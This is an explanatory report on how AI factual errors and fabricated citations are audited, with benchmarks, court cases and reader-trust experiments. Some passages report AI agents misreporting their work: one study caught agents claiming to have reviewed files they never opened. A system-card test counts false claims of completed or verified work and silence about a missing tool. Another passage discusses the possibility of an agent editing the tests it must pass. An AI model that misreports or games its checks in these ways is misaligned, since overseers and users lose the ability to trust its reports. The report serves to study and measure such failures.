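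EAVer needs few searches because it groups claims about the same person or event, searches once for the group and writes a short summary of the evidence, which it reuses for later claims. If the checking model is highly confident about every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. That saves money but makes the audit less effective against persistent errors. If the checking model has learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the answer, it may confidently approve the claim without consulting a record.

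Checkers also make many mistakes when given the right document. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their company's checker on LLM-AggreFact, a set of 29,320 claims paired with source documents and human labels. They report a *balanced accuracy* of 79.5%, level with the best published checker. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

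The system combines several models, including two fast commercial ones that read every claim. Used alone with the evidence supplied, each of these two accepted about 89% of supported claims but also about 33% of unsupported ones. Results also depended on the material. The combined system scored 91% on one of the 11 datasets and 60% on another, where the six leading published systems scored between 59% and 61%. Because all the systems scored about equally low there, the cause is probably the material or its labels.

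Agreement between the two fast models was much more reliable when both were highly confident that a claim was supported. In those cases they were right 98.7% of the time, but those cases made up only a fifth of the claims.

### Three tests for a citation

Citations are easier to check than most claims because each one identifies the record to look for. A reader can look up whether the source exists, whether it contains the quotation, and whether the passage supports the claim.

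A checker can test whether a source exists by searching for its title and comparing the cited authors, venue, year and link with the results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. Those models are obsolete, but some of the findings the paper reviews still matter for checking references. In one set of citations, the fabricated ones always named real journals, and 18% of them included a hyperlink, compared with 5% of the real ones. A checker therefore can't take a familiar journal name or a link as evidence that an article exists without opening the link and finding the article there.

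Researchers differ on which citation errors count as fabrications. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write. Under the definition in *CiteAudit* (2026), this is a hallucinated citation, because no record matches all the essential details. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which found about 300 conference papers with invented references, would probably not count it, because when a similar paper exists, that study requires at least two key details to be wrong. Two audits of the same reference list could therefore report different fabrication rates even if neither made a mistake.

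A failed search doesn't prove fabrication, because databases have gaps and authors mistype titles. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, an automatic search found no matching title for 239 of 904 references. The researchers called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches also failed and the reference contained details that were verifiably made up. This rule avoids false accusations but probably misses some fabrications.

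The quotation test is nearly mechanical but needs careful rules, which *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) sets out for legal cases. Only words inside quotation marks have to appear in the opinion, and an ellipsis allows for missing text between the quoted parts. The checker leaves a word with a bracketed change, such as "[W]here", out of the search because it won't match the original. If the case doesn't exist or has a different name, the checker rejects the whole citation without checking the quotations.

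The third test is the hardest, because a real source with an accurate quotation can still fail to support the claim. Hobbs and Hinson describe an AI-drafted message that credited an attorney with an appellate decision the attorney had written about but not litigated. A search would have confirmed that the decision existed, but only reading the source for the attorney's role would have exposed the error.

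People also misreport the sources they cite. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites a 2015 review of medical literature, which estimated that about 25% of citations misreported their source, with major errors in about 12%. Auditors should therefore compare a model's rate of unsupported citations with the human rate, not with zero. Because people make these errors, a claim repeated in a later paper with a citation is still only weakly supported, so a careful auditor follows the citations back to the original study.

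Software can do most of the first two tests if it has good databases and the full text. The third requires judging whether a source supports a claim. The best automated checkers reach only about 80% balanced accuracy on that task, so human checkers should spend most of their time on the third test.

### Logs, files and repeated tests

For an agent, the outside records are the log of its actions and the files it leaves behind. Suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug and that all 40 tests pass. The log shows whether it ran the tests after its last change. The files show what it changed, including whether it edited the tests. Rerunning the original tests on a clean copy shows whether they pass.

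The log has to come from the software that runs the agent's commands, because a log that the agent writes is another self-report. Smyth and colleagues used such software logs to catch agents claiming to have reviewed files they had never opened.

Developers can also set up a test so that they know in advance which report would be false. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave models tasks that normally need a web search but made the search tool unavailable, then counted how often the final message failed to mention the missing tool. At the highest effort setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks, OpenAI looked for misleading statements, such as false reports of completed or verified work, and Sol made them four times as often as Astra.

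These ratios show a clear improvement between the two models, but a user cannot infer from them how often either one misreports its work. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports and ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products include to discourage such reports.

Rerunning tests also has limits, since passing 40 tests doesn't verify behaviour that none of them covers. The checks may also need correction. Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests agents working at a computer's command line, kept the 66 tasks from version 4.0 but changed the programs that verify the results.

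### The arithmetic of an audit

Suppose 2% of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the true ones:

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Passed | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags, about 27%, are real errors. The audit is still useful, because a person can check 67 claims instead of 1,000 and find 18 of the 20 errors. If a quarter of the claims were false, the same checker would flag 225 false claims and about 38 true ones, so about 86% of the flags would be real. A checker that works well on a weak model's answers can therefore seem worse on a better model's.

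This example assumes a more accurate checker than the two fast models Hobbs and Hinson tested. At the rates they measured for those models, an audit of the same 1,000 claims would flag about 121, of which only 13 would be false, and would miss seven of the 20 errors. The source documents and claims in a real audit will differ from those in the test, so these figures are only a rough guide.

One way to reduce false alarms is to flag a claim only if two checkers reject it. If two checkers with the rates in the table made independent errors, they would both flag about 16 false claims and only two or three true ones. Real checkers tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit is usually smaller. Hobbs and Hinson's system counts a contradiction only if two of its models agree. On a sample of about 3,000 claims, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its strictest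 model alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

A low error rate per claim can also mean a high error rate per answer. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance that an answer with 30 claims contains at least one false claim is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

Error rates per claim and per response also differ in developers' results. According to Aigazine's report on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, the version of the model that reasons before answering got about 0.8% of claims wrong, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Readers therefore need to know whether an error rate counts claims or responses.

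Auditors who can't check everything can estimate the error rate from a random sample, but finding no errors doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 outputs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so an auditor who finds none can only say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs without an error.

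The calculation assumes that the auditor picks outputs at random and recognises every error. If the auditor catches only two thirds of the errors, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with a true error rate of about 1.5%. A sample of answers that users complained about would be worse, because it leaves out the errors nobody noticed.

### Benchmarks and their error rates

A benchmark is an audit for which researchers have prepared the correct answers in advance. Checkers don't have to search for sources, and they avoid most of the difficulty of judging whether a source supports an answer. The results apply only to questions like those in the test.

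*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without searching. A wrong answer loses points and an abstention does not, which removes the usual reward for guessing. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark and publishes the percentage of right answers, a net score that appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and a "hallucination rate". On the page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the definition of this rate is

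hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is a share of only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 57% accuracy for GPT-5.5, and the software vendor CodingFleet reports the model's hallucination rate as 86%. The model failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, so it gave false answers to 86% of that 43%, or about 37% of all questions.

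The same calculation can be used to compare other models. The figures for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 come from a September post by Artificial Analysis (2026). The last column is calculated for every model, and the hallucination rate for Fable 5.2 is calculated from its net score of 67.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
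| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

The hallucination rate rose by nine points from Fable 5 to 5.1, but the net score stayed the same because the newer model attempted more questions and got about two more right and two more wrong per 100. Fable 5.2 is a clearer improvement, with more right answers and about half as many wrong ones. Before testing Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

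Models have improved quickly over the past year. In November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). But a model that gets about one question in eight wrong on this test still makes plenty of errors for an audit to catch.

A model can have a low hallucination rate because it answers correctly or because it often declines to answer. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates that it has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third lowest, 8%, probably because it declines most questions. The Gemini 4 models must also leave many questions unanswered or only partly answered. Neither has a net score above 64, the third-best score, so with so few wrong answers they can't have answered more than about two thirds of the questions correctly.

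GPT-6 Astra's result is easier to interpret as progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points. The model therefore didn't reduce its errors simply by refusing questions that its predecessor could answer.

Other benchmarks define hallucination rate differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026) calculates it as a share of all questions. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions, but their hallucination rates were 30% and 59% because Llama abstained far more often. By the definition Artificial Analysis uses, the rates would be about 49% and 96%.

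The hallucination rate also depends on the task. Hobbs and Hinson cite October 2026 results from a test by the company Vectara, in which models summarise a document they are given. Gemini 4 Argon, one of the two models at 4% on AA-Omniscience, had a rate of 12.1% on this test. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate than the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Evidently, a model that declines factual questions when it should can still add unsupported details to a summary.

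When chatbots can search for answers, they do better on facts that are easy to look up. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on new questions about the news every day for two weeks. On average, they answered 88% of the questions correctly. The best chatbot answered about 95% correctly, missing seven or eight of each day's 150 questions.

Developers' system cards report further results, but they are often hard to translate into everyday error rates. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It counted how many new responses contained any error and how many repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates are much higher than in normal use because it selected difficult cases. The selection may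 also favour a new model, since an older one had already failed on every case. It also excludes errors that no user recognised, for which outside audits are most needed.

Anthropic reports several tests of factual knowledge. On one of them, 100Q-Hard, Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of the questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the model's system card. If the remaining answers were all wrong, the model made an error on about 27% of the questions. The older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right.

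### Missing records, shared errors and omissions

Many claims have no accessible record, such as those about a private conversation, an unpublished result or something that happened an hour ago. For these, a verdict of "not enough information" doesn't show whether the claim is false. *EvoTrustRAG* counts an answer as unsupported if any claim in it is contradicted or lacks enough information. That is sensible for a system that should use only the documents it was given, but it would overstate the number of falsehoods in an ordinary chatbot's answers. Auditors can avoid this by reporting contradicted claims separately from those that lack enough information.

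An outside record may be wrong, outdated or copied from a model's output. Checking a second source helps only if it didn't copy the first. Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of evidence source and the choice of model that judged the answers each affected their factuality scores more than any of the five training methods they were comparing. A small improvement in such a score may therefore reflect a change in how researchers measured factuality.

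Using a model as the judge also brings back the problem of shared errors. Zheng and colleagues found that untrained checkers strongly favour the verdict "supported". Requiring the judge to quote the passage it relied on makes its mistakes easier to find. Auditors can also plant false claims among the model's own and count how many the judge accepts, though planted errors may be easier to detect than those a model makes naturally.

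Cost limits how much anyone can check. EAVer's three searches per answer are far cheaper than SAFE's 107, and a panel of small models can replace one expensive judge. Hobbs and Hinson describe a ten-model system that cost about 1/64 as much as a leading model and scored about 2.9 points lower in balanced accuracy. If an error could do serious harm, though, the savings may not be worth the extra missed errors. It makes sense to check a drug dose before a biographical detail, even if both are equally likely to be wrong.

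A claim-by-claim audit doesn't detect what an answer leaves out. If an answer about a medicine correctly gives its dose, manufacturer and year of approval but omits a dangerous interaction with another drug, it still has perfect precision because every claim is true. Some scores also reward the number of supported claims, but a model can raise that number by adding true statements that don't matter. One of the models that Amatya and colleagues trained included supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. When they stopped counting irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4–15 points for every method that gave long answers.

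An auditor can catch omissions by listing in advance the points that a good answer must cover. In Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, judges grade an agent's legal work against a list of criteria and also check it against the source documents. Work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication. But someone who already knows what a complete answer requires has to write the list. This is practical for a benchmark or a task that a company repeats every day, but much less practical for a person asking about an unfamiliar subject.

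## Failures in real use and why readers miss them

Court filings are a good place to see what happens when the first reader of an AI model's answer doesn't check it against an outside record, because opposing lawyers and judges read the filings too. Both can look up the sources cited, and opposing lawyers have a strong motive to do so.

### Invented authorities in court

In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to continue a case against a boy over something he allegedly did at 11. Her written record referred three times to R v J, a 2024 Court of Appeal judgment that does not exist. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the error only after the CPS sent them the record on 7 October, more than five months after the decision. Bot Mutiny's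 *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) takes the dates from the High Court's October ruling, R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions.

The prosecutor then said she had meant R v JTB, a real decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had drawn from the case were not in that decision either. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the boy's barrister accepted several of the principles as uncontroversial, and that the court rejected the barrister's criticisms of the others. A lawyer could therefore have read the record and agreed with its account of the law without suspecting that the case cited for it was invented.

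The judgment does not explain how R v J got into the record, and it doesn't mention AI. The CPS had admitted in July that it put AI-generated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reports that there were two. Those errors were discovered before the hearing, so they did not affect the argument. The earlier admission makes it reasonable to suspect that AI was also used in the boy's case, but it does not prove it.

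Discovering a fake precedent late can matter more if a judge has already relied on it. *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct* (Mittal, 2026) reports a July ruling by India's Supreme Court that judgments based on invented precedents are void.

In Leiske v. Kidd, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants' reply pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law in it. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using a generative AI tool to revise the text, and filed a corrected version. According to the judge's letter of 1 July, Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the correction removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but left the statements in place.

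For example, the corrected brief still cited Perconti v. Thornton Oil for the idea that fiduciaries' financial interests almost always align with those of the entities they serve. Perconti is a real decision, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

Removing quotation marks makes a false statement harder to catch, because a text search can no longer expose it and someone has to read the decision. The defendants' lawyers read it and also found similar problems in the plaintiffs' summary judgment briefs. The plaintiffs' lawyer answered that the authorities were real and supported the argument, but Perconti, though real, did not support it.

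In November the court fined the lawyer $2,500 but spared the firm. InternetUA's *Навчав колег користуватися ШІ, а сам не перевірив його цитати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the ruling, says that he led the firm's AI subcommittee and trained colleagues to use AI tools. He had left the checking to a junior colleague and a paralegal, although the firm required an experienced lawyer to verify AI output. More than 200 employees had taken the firm's course. He must have known that the software could invent quotations, so ignorance doesn't explain this failure.

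Sometimes the judge finds the error. In An v. Archblock, a 2025 case in the same Delaware court, the judge searched the legal database Westlaw for quotations in a motion and did not find them in any state or federal decision. Skadden's *Robo-Counsel* (2025) notes that the court suspected that AI had been used. In a federal case in Delaware, the court discovered AI-generated authorities in a brief from the previous year. One of the three lawyers responsible said he had received the filing at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

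In each of these cases, a person found the error by looking for the source. Nothing in the accounts suggests that a warning from the software prompted the search. *Who Checks the Citations?* lists several American cases in which lawyers said they didn't check because they lacked time. People who represent themselves are in a worse position, because they usually can't use commercial legal databases and often don't know that a chatbot can make up a case.

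Users of specialised software still need to check its answers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17–33% of queries, although the tools retrieved documents before answering and some vendors had advertised theirs as free of hallucinations. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

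### A support bot's invented policy

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor, found that switching to another computer logged them out of the first. One customer wrote to the support desk, and "Sam" replied that a policy limited each subscription to one device. Sam was a chatbot, and the company had no such policy. Customers took the reply as official, and some announced that they were cancelling. Within hours an employee corrected the claim on Reddit, and a co-founder later apologised. Edwards (2025) reported the episode for Ars Technica in *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar*.

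Customers really were being logged out, so the invented policy seemed to explain what they had experienced. It was also harder to check than a legal citation. A lawyer can look for a case in an independent database, but most customers would treat a support reply as the authoritative record of the company's rules. Only the staff could say for certain that the policy didn't exist, and they stepped in after customers complained in public. An invented rule that annoyed nobody might have gone uncorrected for much longer.

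### Counting the court cases

The best-known count of such errors in court is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It covers decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually citations. Its growth is visible in three dated totals from a mailing-list message by Jones (2025), a web note called *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and a post by the software vendor Vaquill AI (2026).

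| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | 212 | – |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 4.1 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

On the last date, 1,492 of the cases, about two thirds, came from the United States. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a tracker with a similar total, 2,203, and dates 1,264 of its cases to 2026. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected cases. It had 76 cases when Lee published *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* on 3 September 2026, and had reached 100 when *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* appeared on 28 October.

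These numbers could rise because models fabricate more, because more people use them for legal work, or because courts have learned to look for fabrications. *Who Checks the Citations?* helps separate the first cause from the others. The researchers gave 92 drafting requests, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble, to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT, then looked up more than 8,000 resulting case citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

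About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.2% from the best GPT-4o release in 2024 and 6.6% from GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The number of court cases kept growing even though the rate of false citations fell overall. Wider use and closer scrutiny probably account for much of that growth. The newest model in the test is a year old, so the test doesn't measure how often current models invent cases.

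Checking can take more work even if the error rate falls. The later models in the experiment included more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions that a judge might recognise.

### What the counts leave out

A count of known errors doesn't show how often errors occur. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023. The resulting ratio, about one in 42,000, is less reassuring than it sounds because the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI or nobody filed a brief with citations. A useful comparison would need the number of filings drafted with AI, which is unknown.

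The laboratory results suggest how many false citations could be going unrecorded. If errors are independent, a document with ten citations has about a 49% chance of containing at least one false one at GPT-5.1's rate, and about an 11% chance at the best GPT-4o rate. Either people remove most invented citations before filing, or many reach the court and nobody notices, or both. The court records can't show which is true, because they leave out both the errors that lawyers delete before filing and the errors that nobody finds.

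The errors that get caught aren't typical either. The Law Gazette quotes David Howorth, a director at a legal software company, who calls invented authorities the most obvious kind of AI error because anyone who starts looking will find them eventually. A false description of a real case, like that of Perconti, is much less obvious. The experiment on ChatGPT's citations didn't count such misdescriptions, so its rates are also a lower limit.

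The same gap affects conclusions about who makes the mistakes. An analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined 114 cases involving American lawyers, taken from Charlotin's database in October 2025. The lawyer worked alone or in a small firm in 90% of the cases, and half of the cases that named a tool involved ChatGPT. Small firms may check less, but they may also use chatbots more, or large firms may catch more errors before filing. ChatGPT's share could simply reflect its popularity.

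Some entries in lists of AI errors blame AI without proof. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled in State v. Smith on a brief with two fictitious citations. The lawyer could not explain them and said that she had not used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case as a documented AI failure, with "generative artificial intelligence" as the system involved. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* states that it includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls this a judgement call.

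Readers also make the opposite mistake of blaming AI errors on human carelessness, because people have a reason to hide their use of AI. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises a finding by the US Justice Department's office for professional misconduct. The office found that a government lawyer had filed a document with fabricated quotations and told the court it was a draft filed by mistake, without disclosing that the errors came from an AI platform. If the court had believed him, it would have put the errors down to ordinary carelessness.

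Errors that depend on a question's wording hardly appear in these records. A court sees only the answer that a lawyer pasted into a brief, and a customer sees only the reply that the support desk sent. Neither sees how the system would have answered a differently phrased request. If a system invented a case under one wording but not another, the database would list the fabrication without showing that it depended on the wording. The small number of such entries does not indicate how common the problem is, since the experiments described earlier found it only by asking again.

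### Counting from a complete set

Researchers can avoid some of these gaps by checking every document or answer in a set, whether or not anyone has complained about it. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had scanned more than 4,800 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and found about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of them, or about 1% of the papers. Several expert reviewers had read each paper before the conference accepted it.

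Peer reviewers mainly judge a paper's methods and results, and few have time to look up every reference. An invented reference doesn't mean that the findings are false, but the scan shows that expert readers can approve a document containing an easily checked fabrication. The scan probably undercounts fabrications overall, because it covered references and not the claims attached to them.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. They rated about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy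 problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

The 20% is closer than the 45% to a rate of confident errors, because an answer with correct facts could still count toward the 45% if it credited them to the wrong outlet. The 20% is still higher than the roughly 12% that chatbots got wrong in the 2026 test of daily news questions described earlier. But that test scored answers to specific questions, while the broadcasters graded whole replies, which have more room for error. The assistants in the broadcasters' study are also more than a year old, and journalists may apply stricter standards than other readers would.

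Still, this method exposes errors that no user would have reported. A reader who asks a chatbot about an election usually doesn't know the answer, so an outdated name looks the same as a current one. The journalists found such errors because their task was to check every answer.

### How readers judge a confident answer

Experiments on readers show why people outside such a study would miss many of these errors. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they computed from its token probabilities.

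Researchers found two gaps in how people judge a model's answers. People thought the answers were more accurate than they were (the *calibration gap*), and the model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did (the *discrimination gap*). For example, a model may have an internal confidence of 90% in one answer and 50% in another, but explain both in the same assured tone. A reader who has only the explanations may put both at 80%, because the explanations don't show the difference in confidence.

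Longer explanations made this worse by raising people's confidence in the answers without helping them distinguish right from wrong. A language model can write three paragraphs in support of an invented fact as easily as one, but readers may take the length as a sign of careful work. The extra detail from chatbots that are thorough by default can therefore increase trust in a wrong answer.

Professional knowledge helps but doesn't fully protect against bad advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group's recommendations had no errors, while the other's had deliberate errors in three cases.

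The group with sound advice scored about 85% for diagnostic accuracy and the group with flawed advice about 73%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 points, roughly twice the overall difference. The trial was small, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor can learn from a patient. The researchers also chose the errors, so the result doesn't show how often doctors would miss the errors a model makes on its own. But as in the Delaware case, training in the use of AI did not ensure that a professional would catch its mistakes.

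### When the model expresses doubt

Readers do respond to warnings in the text. Steyvers and colleagues rewrote explanations to express low, medium or high confidence, and people's estimates followed the wording. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps shrank. This experiment supports the hedged answers that Yona and colleagues propose, though only for errors about which the model is internally unsure.

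An AI's wording also affects how readily people accept its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. People still accepted some wrong answers even with the first-person hedge.

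A warning can also mark only the doubtful part of an answer. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to research cars with either an ordinary search engine or one built on a language model. People using the language model were faster and, on routine questions, about as accurate. When it gave wrong information, many relied on it anyway. Colouring parts of its answers by the model's confidence helped people notice the errors.

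In all three experiments, people judged answers as part of a short task set by researchers. Unlike these participants, a lawyer with a deadline has a database at hand, a professional duty to use it, and often a colleague who is supposed to have checked already. The experiments show that visible doubt makes people trust an answer less, but they did not test whether it would make a busy professional open the source. A trial could measure this by giving lawyers draft briefs with and without marked doubts and recording which cases they look up.
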